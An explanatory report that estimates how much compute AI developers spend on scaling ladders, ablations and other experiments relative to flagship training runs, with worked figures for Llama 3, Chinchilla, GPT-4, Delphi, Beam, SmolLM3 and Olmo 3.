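# How much compute AI developers spend on experiments before a flagship training run

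## What counts as an experiment, and what it is measured against

A company that builds large language models trains its flagship model in one long computation on thousands of chips. Beforehand, it trains many smaller models to choose the flagship's size, data and settings, and to check that the large run will work. Companies rarely publish how much compute these experiments use. Estimates range from under 1% of the flagship run's compute to several times as much, and much of that spread comes from people counting different things.

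A model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly each time to improve the prediction. Before training, the developer has to choose settings such as the number of parameters, the number of tokens, the amounts of code and ordinary web text, and the size of each adjustment. A developer could train ten versions of a small model and keep the best, but a flagship takes too much compute for that. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) observe in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that it is typically feasible to train such models only once, which makes it critical to estimate the best settings in advance.

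*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) puts the training of Meta's largest Llama 3 model, from 2024, at 30.84 million GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour, so the training would take about 78 days on the 16,384 chips that Meta used at full scale. Comparing five mixtures of data at full size would have occupied those chips for over a year.

Developers experiment on small models in the hope that the results will hold for larger ones. This can work very well. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 smaller models and concluded that Gopher was far too big for its compute budget, and that a model a quarter of the size, trained on about four times as much text, should do better. They built that model, Chinchilla, with the same compute, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

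### From arithmetic to dollars

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. For most language models a short formula is good enough:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 in the formula comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). To process one token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much computation, or 4 FLOP per parameter. The formula leaves out the computation that relates tokens to one another, which is small unless the texts are very long. For Llama 3, the formula gives 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the figure in Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

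Many newer models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, the formula counts only the active parameters, as in *FLAME-MoE* (2025). *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion per token, and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for that training run, less than a tenth of Llama 3's training compute.

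Getting from FLOP to money takes two more steps:

GPU-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

cost = GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour

Utilisation, or MFU, is the fraction of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a training job achieves. It is always well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Meta's H100 chips have a peak of about 989 trillion FLOP per second and reached about 400 trillion on Llama 3, or about 41% utilisation. At that speed, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP should take 26 million GPU-hours, but the reported number is 17% higher. Interruptions could explain up to two thirds of the gap, since Meta had 466 of them in one 54-day stretch and says only that its effective training time was above 90%. A slower final stage on long texts probably explains some of the rest.

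A common assumption is that a GPU-hour costs $2. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) uses this price, and so does *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026), where it is close to the 2026 median rental price for the chip used. At $2 per GPU-hour, Llama 3's training run cost about $62 million.

These conversions are imprecise. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training and a price of $1.50 to $3. The same number of FLOP costs almost five times as much at 15% utilisation and $3 as at 35% and $1.50. Utilisation also depends on which peak speed is used. The pre-training hours for DeepSeek-V3, which was trained partly in 8-bit arithmetic, imply about 340 trillion FLOP per second per chip. That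 is 35% of the chip's peak for 16-bit arithmetic but about 17% of its peak for 8-bit.

In this report, the final training run is the run that directly produced a released model, including post-training. Pre-training on large amounts of text comes first, and post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Epoch AI says pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, but that later stages now use significant compute that regulators' counts often miss.

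### Ladders, ablations and derisking runs

Small experiments are informative because of scaling laws, which are formulas for how a model's error falls as the model, its data or its compute grows. The usual measure of error is the loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text it has not seen. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts it by about the same percentage, roughly 11% in their experiments when the model size was well chosen. Some of their trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, so a developer can fit the line to small runs and extend it to estimate the loss of a large one.

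A scaling ladder is a planned series of small runs at rising compute budgets, used to predict results at a larger budget. The most common design uses IsoFLOP runs, which have equal compute but different model sizes. The developer picks a budget, such as 10¹⁸ FLOP, and trains a range of models on it. At that budget, a model with 100 million parameters can train on about 1.7 billion tokens, and one with 200 million on half as many. The smallest models do badly because they have too little capacity, and the largest because they train on too little text, so the loss is lowest at a size in between. The developer estimates that size by fitting a parabola to the losses. After repeating this at larger budgets, the developer fits a power law to the best sizes and extrapolates it to the flagship's budget. *FLAME-MoE* used four budgets with 16 models at each. The method is still in use, and *Continuous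 Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026) applied it at five budgets to a different family of language models.

The extrapolation factor is the compute of the final run divided by the compute of the largest experiment used to predict it. For Llama 3, whose largest such experiment used 10²² FLOP, the factor was 3,800.

The runs on a ladder need good settings, or the line fitted to them will be wrong. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and the data only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, and traced the difference partly to the earlier team's use of one learning-rate schedule for runs of every length. Finding good settings also takes compute. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), the search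 used about as much compute as the runs behind a scaling-law fit. Counting only the ladder runs could therefore miss half of the compute needed to produce the fit.

An ablation is a training run that changes one ingredient, such as the data mix, to see whether it helps. To judge a small specialised dataset, for instance, Meta took a half-trained Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and trained it on 40 billion more tokens, 30% of them from the new dataset. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, each such test uses about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, not counting the training of the half-trained model, which the tests share. That is about one twenty-thousandth of the compute for the flagship run, so two hundred tests would use about 1%. The total compute used for ablations depends mostly on how many a developer runs, which developers seldom disclose.

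A derisking run tests whether a planned large run will work. Derisking runs are the most compute-intensive kind of experiment, sometimes done at a sizeable fraction of the planned run's scale because some faults may not show up in small models. A single derisking run at a tenth of Llama 3's compute would use as much compute as about 2,000 of Meta's dataset tests. Epoch AI uses the term more broadly, for experimental runs before a final run in general. The categories also overlap. Meta chose its data mix by training several small models on each candidate, using them to predict how a large model would do, and then training a larger model on the mix it had picked. This was an ablation that used ladders and ended with something like a derisking run.

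### Three ratios

Three ratios are in use, and they answer different questions.

- **Ladder overhead** is the compute of the scaling ladder divided by the compute of the final run.
- **Development overhead** is the compute of all experiments, failed runs and restarts for a model or model family, divided by the compute of its final run or runs.
- **Final-run share** is the part of a company's R&D compute that goes to final training runs of released models. R&D compute here means everything the company uses other than to serve customers, including synthetic data and models it never releases.

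Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute on its final training run. In the same year, it uses 1 unit on the ladder, 49 on other experiments, failures and restarts for that model, and 850 on basic research, synthetic data and an unreleased model. Measured against the final run, the ladder overhead is 1% and the development overhead is 50%. The final-run share is 10%, because it is measured against the year's total of 1,000 units.

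The ratios are nested because the ladder is part of the model's development, which is part of the company's R&D. With L for the ladder, E for all the model's experiments, F for the final run and R for all R&D compute:

L/F ≤ E/F ≤ (R − F)/F

This holds only if all the quantities cover the same models and period and use the same unit. In practice, ladder overheads are usually given in FLOP and final-run shares in dollars, which makes them hard to compare.

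An overhead, which is measured against the final run, is also easy to confuse with a share, which is measured against the total. If experiments use 50% as much compute as the final run, they account for 33% of the total. In general, an overhead of x makes experiments x/(1 + x) of the total. If the final run's share is s, other R&D uses (1 − s)/s times as much compute as the final run, so a share of 10% means nine times as much.

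| Experiments ÷ final run | Experiments as part of total | Final run as part of total |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 99% |
| 10% | 9% | 91% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 300% | 75% | 25% |
| 900% | 90% | 10% |

The distinction matters mainly when the overhead is large. *DeepLoop* (2026), a paper on models that pass data through the same layers repeatedly, reports 3,700 GPU-hours for its published language-modelling results and 7,000 for exploratory runs that were left out. The paper has no flagship run, but if the published results are treated as one, the experiments are 65% of the total and the overhead is 189%. OpenAI's 2024 spending, about a tenth of which went to final runs by Epoch AI's estimate, belongs near the bottom row of the table.

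### What the accounts leave out

Most official counting rules exist to decide which models a regulation covers, and they deliberately leave out nearly all experiments. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers need not count compute that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research into better training techniques. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also leaves out discarded versions and branches of a model. These exclusions are reasonable if compute is a proxy for what the model can do, but they make the count unhelpful for working out how much compute the model took to develop. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute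 Accounting* (2025) would instead have developers count all of a project's compute, item by item, with exceptions for existing open resources and for work done only to reduce risks to society.

Developers' own figures can be just as narrow. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report states that its $5.576 million training cost covers the official training run and excludes earlier research and ablations. When a crash forces a restart, the lost work is included in GPU-hours but not in a compute estimate based on parameters and training tokens.

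The European Commission asks developers to count synthetic data, meaning text that a model generates for training, only in some cases. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. If the whole experiment fails and the developer throws the data away, none of it counts. Evaluation, meaning tests of what a model can do, is also exempt. R&D compute includes both synthetic data and evaluation, so a final-run share reflects them even where a development overhead does not.

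Unreleased models alone can substantially change the final-run share. If a developer trains two equally large flagships and releases only one, that share cannot exceed 50%, however few small experiments the developer runs.

Measuring compute in money includes idle chips, because a company pays for chips while researchers debug, while jobs wait to start and after jobs fail. Denain and Wu point out that research therefore tends to get fewer FLOP per dollar than final runs do. If final runs take 10% of spending and everything else runs at half their utilisation, the rest costs nine times as much as the final runs but performs only 4.5 times as many FLOP. Final runs then account for 18% of FLOP. Some accounts omit idle time. *Virtual Cell Research Campaign*, for example, counts the 2,020 GPU-hours its jobs used, not the full time the team held the machine.

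Some experiments serve several models, which makes it hard to decide how much of their compute to count toward each one. The problem is mild within one model family. Meta trained its 8- and 70-billion-parameter models with recipes similar to the flagship's, and if each saw about 15 trillion tokens, including them raises the compute of the final runs by less than a fifth. Experiments shared across generations are much harder to account for. DeepSeek had already validated the two main parts of V3's architecture in V2, so V3 benefited from experiments that an account of V3 alone would leave out.

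## What published scaling ladders cost

A few developers have published enough detail to work out how much compute their scaling ladders used. For IsoFLOP runs, you multiply each compute budget by the number of models trained at that budget, then add up the results. Papers usually give the budgets, but readers often have to count dots on a graph to find the number of runs.

### Llama 3

Meta's ladder for Llama 3 is unusually well documented for a model of that size. Meta trained models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters at ten budgets: 6 × 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹, 3 × 10¹⁹, 6 × 10¹⁹, 10²⁰, 3 × 10²⁰, 6 × 10²⁰, 10²¹, 3 × 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP. It then fitted this power law to the best number of training tokens at each budget, where C is the compute budget:

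best number of tokens ≈ 0.29 × C^0.537

At the top of the ladder, this gives about 190 billion tokens, which leaves enough compute for a model of about 9 billion parameters. For the flagship's budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Meta's extrapolation gave 16.55 trillion tokens and 402 billion parameters. Meta chose 15.6 trillion tokens and 405 billion parameters. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the curves get flatter around their lowest point as budgets grow, so a model slightly larger or smaller than the best size performs nearly as well.

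Extrapolating this far magnifies small errors in the exponent. Meta's text rounds it to 0.53, which would give only 10.5 trillion tokens for the flagship. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a re-analysis of the ladder, cites 0.537, which gives 15.8 trillion.

Meta also wanted to forecast the flagship's scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do. Loss does not translate directly into scores, and a small model may do little better than guessing even while the probability it assigns to the right answers is rising steadily. Meta therefore first fitted a line relating training compute to the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer, using only models from the ladder. It then fitted an S-shaped curve relating this log probability to the share of questions answered correctly, using both the ladder models and its older Llama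 2 models, some of which had used more compute than any run on the ladder. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the forecast was only slightly below the flagship's actual score.

The dataset that Czech and colleagues released with their paper contains 133 points traced from Meta's graph. Each point is probably a separate run, because Meta lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) on a schedule matched to the length of the run, so a half-finished long run cannot substitute for a short one.

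One run at each of the ten budgets would use 1.51 × 10²² FLOP. If the 133 runs were spread evenly, at 13.3 per budget, the ladder would use 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP, or 0.53% of the flagship's compute. That share depends mostly on how many of the runs were at 10²² FLOP. If 5 were, and the rest were spread evenly over the smaller budgets, the share would be 0.32%. If 15 were, it would be 0.57%.

The ladder therefore probably used 0.3% to 0.6% of the flagship's compute. At the flagship's speed of 400 trillion FLOP per second per chip, this is 85,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours, or $170,000 to $300,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Meta's 16,384 chips could have done the work in five to nine hours, compared with 78 days for the flagship. Small runs may have used the chips less efficiently, but even at half the speed the ladder would have taken less than a day.

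If Meta did the same number of runs at each budget, the 10²² FLOP budget accounts for two thirds of the ladder's compute and the top two budgets for 86%. The six smallest together account for about 3%, so doubling the number of runs at all six would have added only about 3% to the total. Adding one more budget at 3 × 10²² FLOP would have tripled it.

### Was the ladder too cheap?

Czech and colleagues argue that Meta's method of fitting parabolas gave the wrong answer. They compare it with fitting a formula to all the runs at once:

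loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain however large both became. The other four letters are constants to be fitted. If α and β differ, the loss at a fixed budget rises faster on one side of the best model size than on the other, so the lowest point of a fitted parabola is slightly to one side of the true best size. A second error arises when a developer misjudges the best size and trains most of the models on one side of it. If these guesses get worse as the budgets grow, the estimated exponent will also be wrong.

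On Meta's data, the parabolas gave a training token count about 60% higher than the formula did. Czech and colleagues estimate that following the parabolas wasted 6.5% of the flagship's compute, because a better-proportioned model could have reached the same loss with that much less. When they removed badly placed runs and budgets whose curves were too flat to have a clear lowest point, the two methods agreed and the estimated waste fell to almost zero.

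If they are right, Meta wasted 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 11 to 20 times the compute of the whole ladder. They value this at $1.4 million, but it comes to about $4 million using Meta's reported GPU-hours at $2 each. The estimate is uncertain. Their dollar figures imply a 90% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 13% of the budget, and the estimate assumes the formula holds at thousands of times the compute of the largest run they fitted. Still, a second ladder with better-placed runs would have used well under 1% of the flagship's compute, and a better fit to the existing runs would have needed almost none, so compute probably didn't limit the ladder's quality.

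### Experiments that Meta mentions but does not measure

The 133 runs were used to choose the model size. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* mentions many other experiments but does not report how much compute they used.

The data mix is probably the most important. Meta does not say how many candidate mixes it compared or how large the models were. If it tested ten mixes, each with a ladder as large as the one used to choose the model size, those experiments would have used 3% to 6% of the flagship's compute. They could easily have used much less, since comparing two mixes does not require finding the best model size for each.

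Meta also tested ways of cleaning web pages, classifiers for selecting high-quality text, and different proportions of non-English text. It tried at least one architectural change, a rule that stops the model from relating tokens from different documents to each other. Meta found that this made little difference in standard pre-training.

Meta also tested small datasets by annealing, which means training a model on selected data while reducing the learning rate to zero. Each test took about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, so between 65 and 115 of them would match the compute of the whole ladder. Annealing on practice questions from two mathematics benchmarks raised the 8-billion-parameter model's scores by 24.0% on one and 6.4% on the other, but did almost nothing for the 405-billion-parameter flagship. Meta does not give the length of the flagship experiment. If it used 40 billion tokens, like the dataset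 tests, it took 9.7 × 10²² FLOP, or roughly half as much as the ladder.

### Chinchilla and DeepSeek LLM

DeepMind's ladder for Chinchilla used far more compute relative to the model it led to. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which works out to 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 smaller models beforehand.

DeepMind never released the raw results, as *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) notes, so other researchers have had to recover them from the graphs it published. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues used 240 recovered runs to refit the scaling law. The dataset from Czech and colleagues places 123 of the recovered runs on nine IsoFLOP budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Meta later used the same nine budgets for Llama 3 and added one at 10²² FLOP.

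One run at each of Chinchilla's nine compute budgets would use 5.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, a third of the equivalent figure for Llama 3. If the 123 runs were spread evenly across these budgets, they would have used 7.0 × 10²² FLOP, or 12% of the compute for the final run. If only 5 of them were at the top budget, the share would be 8%. These estimates leave out about 280 other models. If those models used as much compute on average as the 123, all the experiments together would have used between a quarter and two fifths as much compute as the final run.

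Chinchilla's ladder overhead was some 20 times higher than Llama 3's, largely because of the difference in final model compute. Meta's ladder used two to three times as much compute as the 123 Chinchilla runs, but its final model used 65 times as much as Chinchilla. The extrapolation factor rose from about 200 to 3,800. DeepMind also needed enough runs to persuade other researchers, because it was trying to overturn the accepted view of how large models should be. Meta could start from the published answer and check whether it held for its own data.

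Chinchilla's results were less precise than one might expect from the extra runs. Hoffmann and colleagues analysed their experiments in several ways. For a model of 67 billion parameters, the parabola method gave an optimum of 1.7 trillion training tokens, while the formula for loss gave 4.1 trillion, which would take about 2.5 times as much training compute. Besiroglu and colleagues later found that the published formula fit the recovered runs poorly, by a margin far too large to be chance.

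DeepSeek, the developer of DeepSeek-V3, used the same parabola method for an early model, DeepSeek LLM. Czech and colleagues compare its curves with those of Chinchilla and Llama 3 and find the same faults in all three. At some budgets, most of the runs lie on one side of the lowest point, and how far off-centre they are varies between budgets. Czech and colleagues stress that these are among the most careful scaling studies published. DeepSeek also found that, at a given compute budget, the best learning rate and batch size (the amount of text the model processes between adjustments) tend to be similar for models of different sizes. A developer can therefore save compute by searching thoroughly with one model per budget and reusing most of the result for the other sizes.

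### GPT-4

OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4 or how many experiments it ran beforehand. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted the model's final loss from smaller models that used "at most 10,000x less compute". The phrase is ambiguous, but presumably means that the largest of these used one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI also predicted some other aspects of performance from models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute.

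The forecast used a power law plus a constant:

loss = a × C^b + c

The constant c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and b is negative, so the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. OpenAI measured the loss on internal code that was not in the training data. It predicted the final run's loss shortly after that run began, without using any results from the run, and the prediction was very accurate.

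This kind of ladder can take very little compute. Meta needed a dozen or so runs at each compute budget to choose a model size, but a developer can predict the loss of a recipe it has already chosen with one run per budget. Fifty runs, each using one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, would have added 0.5% to the total. If each had used one thousandth, they would have added 5%.

Working out how to make such a forecast could take far more compute than the small runs it is based on. OpenAI says that it developed infrastructure and optimisation methods that behave predictably at many scales because extensive tuning was not feasible on a model as large as GPT-4. The results of small runs only follow a smooth curve once the developer knows how to adjust the settings for each size. The experiments OpenAI ran to learn this are not part of the forecast, and nobody outside the company knows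 how much compute they took.

### Two ladders from 2026

Chinchilla, GPT-4 and Llama 3 are all at least two years old, and most leading developers have since stopped publishing details of their scaling experiments. Two more recent projects published enough information for a rough estimate of how much compute those experiments used.

The first is Delphi, a set of models from Marin, a community that trains language models in the open. *Meta Models* (2026) describes Delphi as 88 runs that all follow one recipe. Of these, 81 used between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP each. The other seven tested the predictions: three at 10²¹ FLOP, three at 10²² and one at 10²³. According to the model card for Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, one of the 81, a forecast registered in advance came within 0.2% of the largest run's loss.

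According to the card, the forecast also used 300 times less compute than the largest run. That figure must be the ratio of the largest run's compute to the ladder's top budget, rounded down from 333. It cannot describe the whole ladder, because a single run at the top budget of 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP already uses 1/333 of the largest run's 10²³ FLOP, and the ladder had 81 runs. If those runs were spread evenly over five budgets, each about three times the one before, they used 7.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, for a ladder overhead of 7%. The overhead would be at most 24%, even if all 81 runs were at the top budget.

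The test runs, which checked the forecast at intermediate budgets, used much more compute. The six at 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP add up to 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, or 33% of the largest run. Marin trained three copies at each budget, with different random starting points, to see how much the results vary by chance. A company in a hurry might train only one at each budget, which would still take 11% of the largest run's compute, more than the estimate for the 81 runs behind the forecast.

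Marin forecast benchmark scores in two steps, as Meta did. It found that accuracy stays near chance below about 10²¹ FLOP, even though the probabilities of the correct answers improve smoothly. The 81 small runs therefore couldn't show how probabilities translate into scores, so Marin fitted that step to models from outside the project. Delphi's ladder overhead excludes the compute that went into those models, just as Llama 3's excludes the compute for Llama 2.

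The second project is Beam, an open model released in November 2026 by the American company Reflection. Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters per token and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Unlike Meta, Reflection used its ladder to decide whether to accept each proposed change to the data, the architecture or the training method.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) sets out the procedure. Reflection trained a baseline at several sizes, from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, and fitted a curve relating compute to loss. It then trained models with the proposed change at the same sizes and calculated

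compute efficiency = compute the baseline would need for the same loss ÷ compute actually used

A value of 1.10 means the baseline would have needed 10% more compute to do as well. Reflection treated differences of less than 5% as noise. It accepted a change if the gain held up across model sizes and the change didn't make training unstable or harm benchmark scores. From time to time, it combined many accepted changes, trained a model with them at the next size up, and made the result the new baseline.

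Every model on this ladder trained on the same number of tokens per active parameter, so doubling the active parameters also doubles the training tokens and quadruples the compute. Going from 300 million to 23.4 billion active parameters therefore multiplies compute by about 6,100, which fits Reflection's description of the range as four orders of magnitude. The report does not give the ladder's ratio of tokens to active parameters, but it was probably close to the flagship's, about 1,000 to one.

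On that assumption, a single run with 6 billion active parameters took 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 6.6% of Beam's pre-training compute and as much as the high estimate for Llama 3's entire ladder. If the sizes doubled at each step, training one model at every size would take about 9% of Beam's pre-training compute. Most changes presumably never reached the largest sizes. Testing a change at only 500 million and 1 billion parameters would use about 0.23%, so a hundred such tests would use 23%.

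These percentages would be smaller if measured against the full training run rather than pre-training alone. Reflection pre-trained Beam on 6,144 chips for slightly less than four weeks. It then used about 10,500 chips for four weeks of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results. The two stages together used at least 2.7 times as much chip-time as pre-training alone, so the 9% becomes about 3%. Reinforcement learning also needs its own experiments, which a pre-training ladder does not include.

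### The estimates side by side

The table compares each ladder with the pre-training compute of the model at the end of it.

| Model | Final run (FLOP) | Largest ladder run (FLOP) | Extrapolation factor | Runs counted | Ladder overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (2022) | 5.9 × 10²³ | 3 × 10²¹ | 200 | 123 of over 400 | 8–12% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | undisclosed | undisclosed | up to 10,000 | undisclosed | 0.01% per run at a factor of 10,000 |
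| Llama 3 (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 10²² | 3,800 | 133 | 0.3–0.6% |
| Delphi (2026) | 10²³ | 3 × 10²⁰ | 333 | 81 | about 7%, plus 33% for test runs |
| Beam (2026) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | about 2 × 10²³ | about 15 | one per size | about 9% for each full pass |

The figures for Llama 3 and Chinchilla are the most reliable because they are based on known budgets and a count of runs. The Delphi figure depends on a guess about how the runs were distributed, and the Beam figure depends on a guess about tokens per parameter.

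The overhead is lowest where the extrapolation factor is highest, mostly because of arithmetic. With a factor of 3,800, a hundred runs at the top budget use less than 3% of the flagship's compute, while with a factor of 15 a single run uses almost 7%. Beam's position in the table is therefore due to Reflection choosing to test changes much closer to full size than Meta did when it chose the size of Llama 3. It does not show that ladders take more compute now than in 2024. Meta's larger test of its data mix might have been similar in size to one of Reflection's bigger runs, but its compute isn't known.

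### The runs that nobody publishes

The actual overheads were all higher than these figures, because developers publish the runs they used in the final fit and leave out most of the earlier ones.

Some of the missing runs are searches for good settings. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026), which covers an experimental architecture, describes these searches unusually clearly. At each compute budget, the developers searched for the best learning rate and batch size with one representative model, then tried learning rates close to the best one for every other model. Their graph shows only the best result for each model. If they tried five learning rates per model, the full ladder took about five times as much compute as the runs on the graph.

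In its description of the Llama 3 ladder, Meta gives a range of learning rates that depended on model size but does not say how it chose them. If the search for these rates took as much compute as the ladder itself, as in the 2024 study of settings described earlier, the overhead would rise to between 0.6% and 1.1%. Reflection ran what it calls extensive sweeps at the smaller sizes to learn how the learning rate should change with scale.

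The missing runs also include ladders that went wrong. A developer might have to start again after finding a bug in the data, or after finding that the best model size lies outside the range it tested. Reflection found that its smallest models gave little useful signal. It also realised that a small model given a simple sample of the flagship's data would train mostly on fresh text, while the flagship would train on some of the same text many times. It corrected for this by giving shorter runs proportionally smaller pools of data. Developers often learn such lessons from misleading runs, and the report gives no count of those.

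Chinchilla is the only case in the table where outsiders can estimate the gap, because DeepMind gave a total number of models. The recovered data covers 240 of more than 400 runs, so at least 40% are missing. DeepMind's total may also leave out runs it didn't consider good enough to analyse.

Unpublished ladders would add little to the total for a model like Llama 3 unless there were a great many of them. If Meta discarded nine ladders for each one it published, all of them together would use only 3% to 6% of the flagship run's compute. Reaching 50% would take roughly 90 to 155 ladders. If developers spend half as much compute on experiments as on the final run, or several times as much, most of it must go to ablations, derisking runs, large runs that fail, and post-training experiments rather than to choosing a model's size.

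## Projects that reported all their development compute

A few projects have disclosed the compute for their experiments, failures and restarts as well as for the final run. Most come from research groups that release their models openly, and their final runs are small compared with a commercial flagship's. In the recent accounts, development compute ranges from about 50% to 460% of the final run's, compared with well under 1% for Llama 3's ladder alone.

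### SmolLM3

Hugging Face, a company that hosts and develops open AI models, gives the clearest breakdown. Its SmolLM3 model, from 2025, has 3 billion parameters and trained on 11 trillion tokens. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) lists the compute for the main run and for the work around it:

| Item | Chips × days | GPU-hours | Relative to main run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pre-training run | 384 × 30 | 276,480 | 100% |
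| Pre-training ablations | 192 × 15 | 69,120 | 25% |
| Mid-training ablations | 192 × 10 | 46,080 | 17% |
| Restart and debugging | 384 × 3, 192 × 4 | 46,080 | 17% |
| All development | | 161,280 | 58% |

The main run therefore took 63% of the total. The overhead may be 67% rather than 58%, because the guide gives 20 days of pre-training ablations in its text but 15 in its table.

Hugging Face ran over 100 ablations. Its standard test trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, which took about 300 GPU-hours (a day and a half on eight GPUs). It also trained the full 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens instead of 11 trillion. At the main run's speed, each of these tests took about 2,500 GPU-hours, or 0.9% of the main run. A hundred standard tests would have used only 30,000 of the 115,200 GPU-hours that went to ablations, so the full-size tests probably account for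 most of the rest.

After training on 1 trillion tokens, Hugging Face restarted the run because of a bug in how the training software split the model across chips. At the main run's speed, that many tokens take about 25,000 GPU-hours, close to the three days on 384 chips in the table. The standard tests could not have caught the bug because they did not split the model.

The small experiments here may have used chips at least as efficiently as the main run, though small experiments often use them less efficiently. The standard tests processed 42,000 tokens per second per chip, or about 250 trillion FLOP per second, while the main run averaged about 200 trillion, including downtime. The overhead in FLOP could therefore be close to 58% too, unless many chips sat idle between tests. The table would not show idle time, since its GPU-hours are chips multiplied by days.

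The largest omission is post-training, which has no line in the table. Mid-training, a shorter stage after the main run, taught the model to handle long texts and to reason, according to Hugging Face's *SmolLM3*. The long-text part used 100 billion tokens, which would take about 2,500 GPU-hours at the main run's speed. The ablations for mid-training probably used several times as much compute as the stage itself. If the same was true of post-training, the table could be leaving out a large amount of compute.

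The table also leaves out work on earlier models. Hugging Face started from a recipe that had worked for SmolLM2, a model about half the size, and from an architecture like that of Meta's Llama models.

### Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, has published two accounts of the compute used to develop its Olmo models. The newer one, *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026), includes post-training. It reports the GPU-hours used to develop Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Ai2 released each size in two versions, one that reasons at length before answering and one that answers directly.

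| Stage | Final runs (thousand GPU-hours) | Development (thousand GPU-hours) | Development ÷ final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 1,285 | 2,790 | 2.2 |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 62 | 2,419 | 39 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 21 | 278 | 13 |
| Tuning on preferred answers | 2 | 65 | 34 |
| Reinforcement learning | 115 | 1,297 | 11 |
| Total | 1,485 | 6,850 | 4.6 |

Development used 461% as much compute as the final runs, which therefore account for 18% of the total. Development covers searches for good settings, data experiments, ablations and failed runs. The account breaks down development compute by stage rather than purpose, so nobody outside Ai2 can tell how much went to failed runs.

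The later stages have very high overheads because their final runs are short but each stage still requires many choices. Mid-training the 7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens took 4,848 GPU-hours. The experiments on mid-training and data mixing used about as much compute as 500 such runs. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers tested individual data sources in small, separate experiments, and then tested combinations of them on a whole model, checking, among other things, how well it responded to post-training.

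Morrison and colleagues attribute the high overhead to the growing number of training stages, each with its own round of experiments, but this explains only part of it. Although post-training experiments used 1.64 million GPU-hours, more than all the final runs combined, pre-training and mid-training account for 76% of development compute, and the overhead would still be 387% without post-training. Pre-training experiments alone used as much compute as 12 full pre-training runs of the 7-billion-parameter model.

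The line between an experiment and a final run is sometimes arbitrary. Ai2 fine-tuned four copies of the 32-billion-parameter model with different learning rates, then merged two of them. The account counts the merged pair as final runs and presumably the other two as development.

The 461% excludes the compute used to generate synthetic data. Ai2 generated this data on a different supercomputer, using 4.9 million GPU-hours on weaker chips that draw about a third as much power. Morrison and colleagues list these hours separately because they are not comparable to the other GPU-hours. They estimate that generating the data caused 675 tonnes of carbon emissions, slightly more than the 647 tonnes from all the final runs. Counting these emissions as part of development would raise the overhead, measured in carbon, from 426% to 530%.

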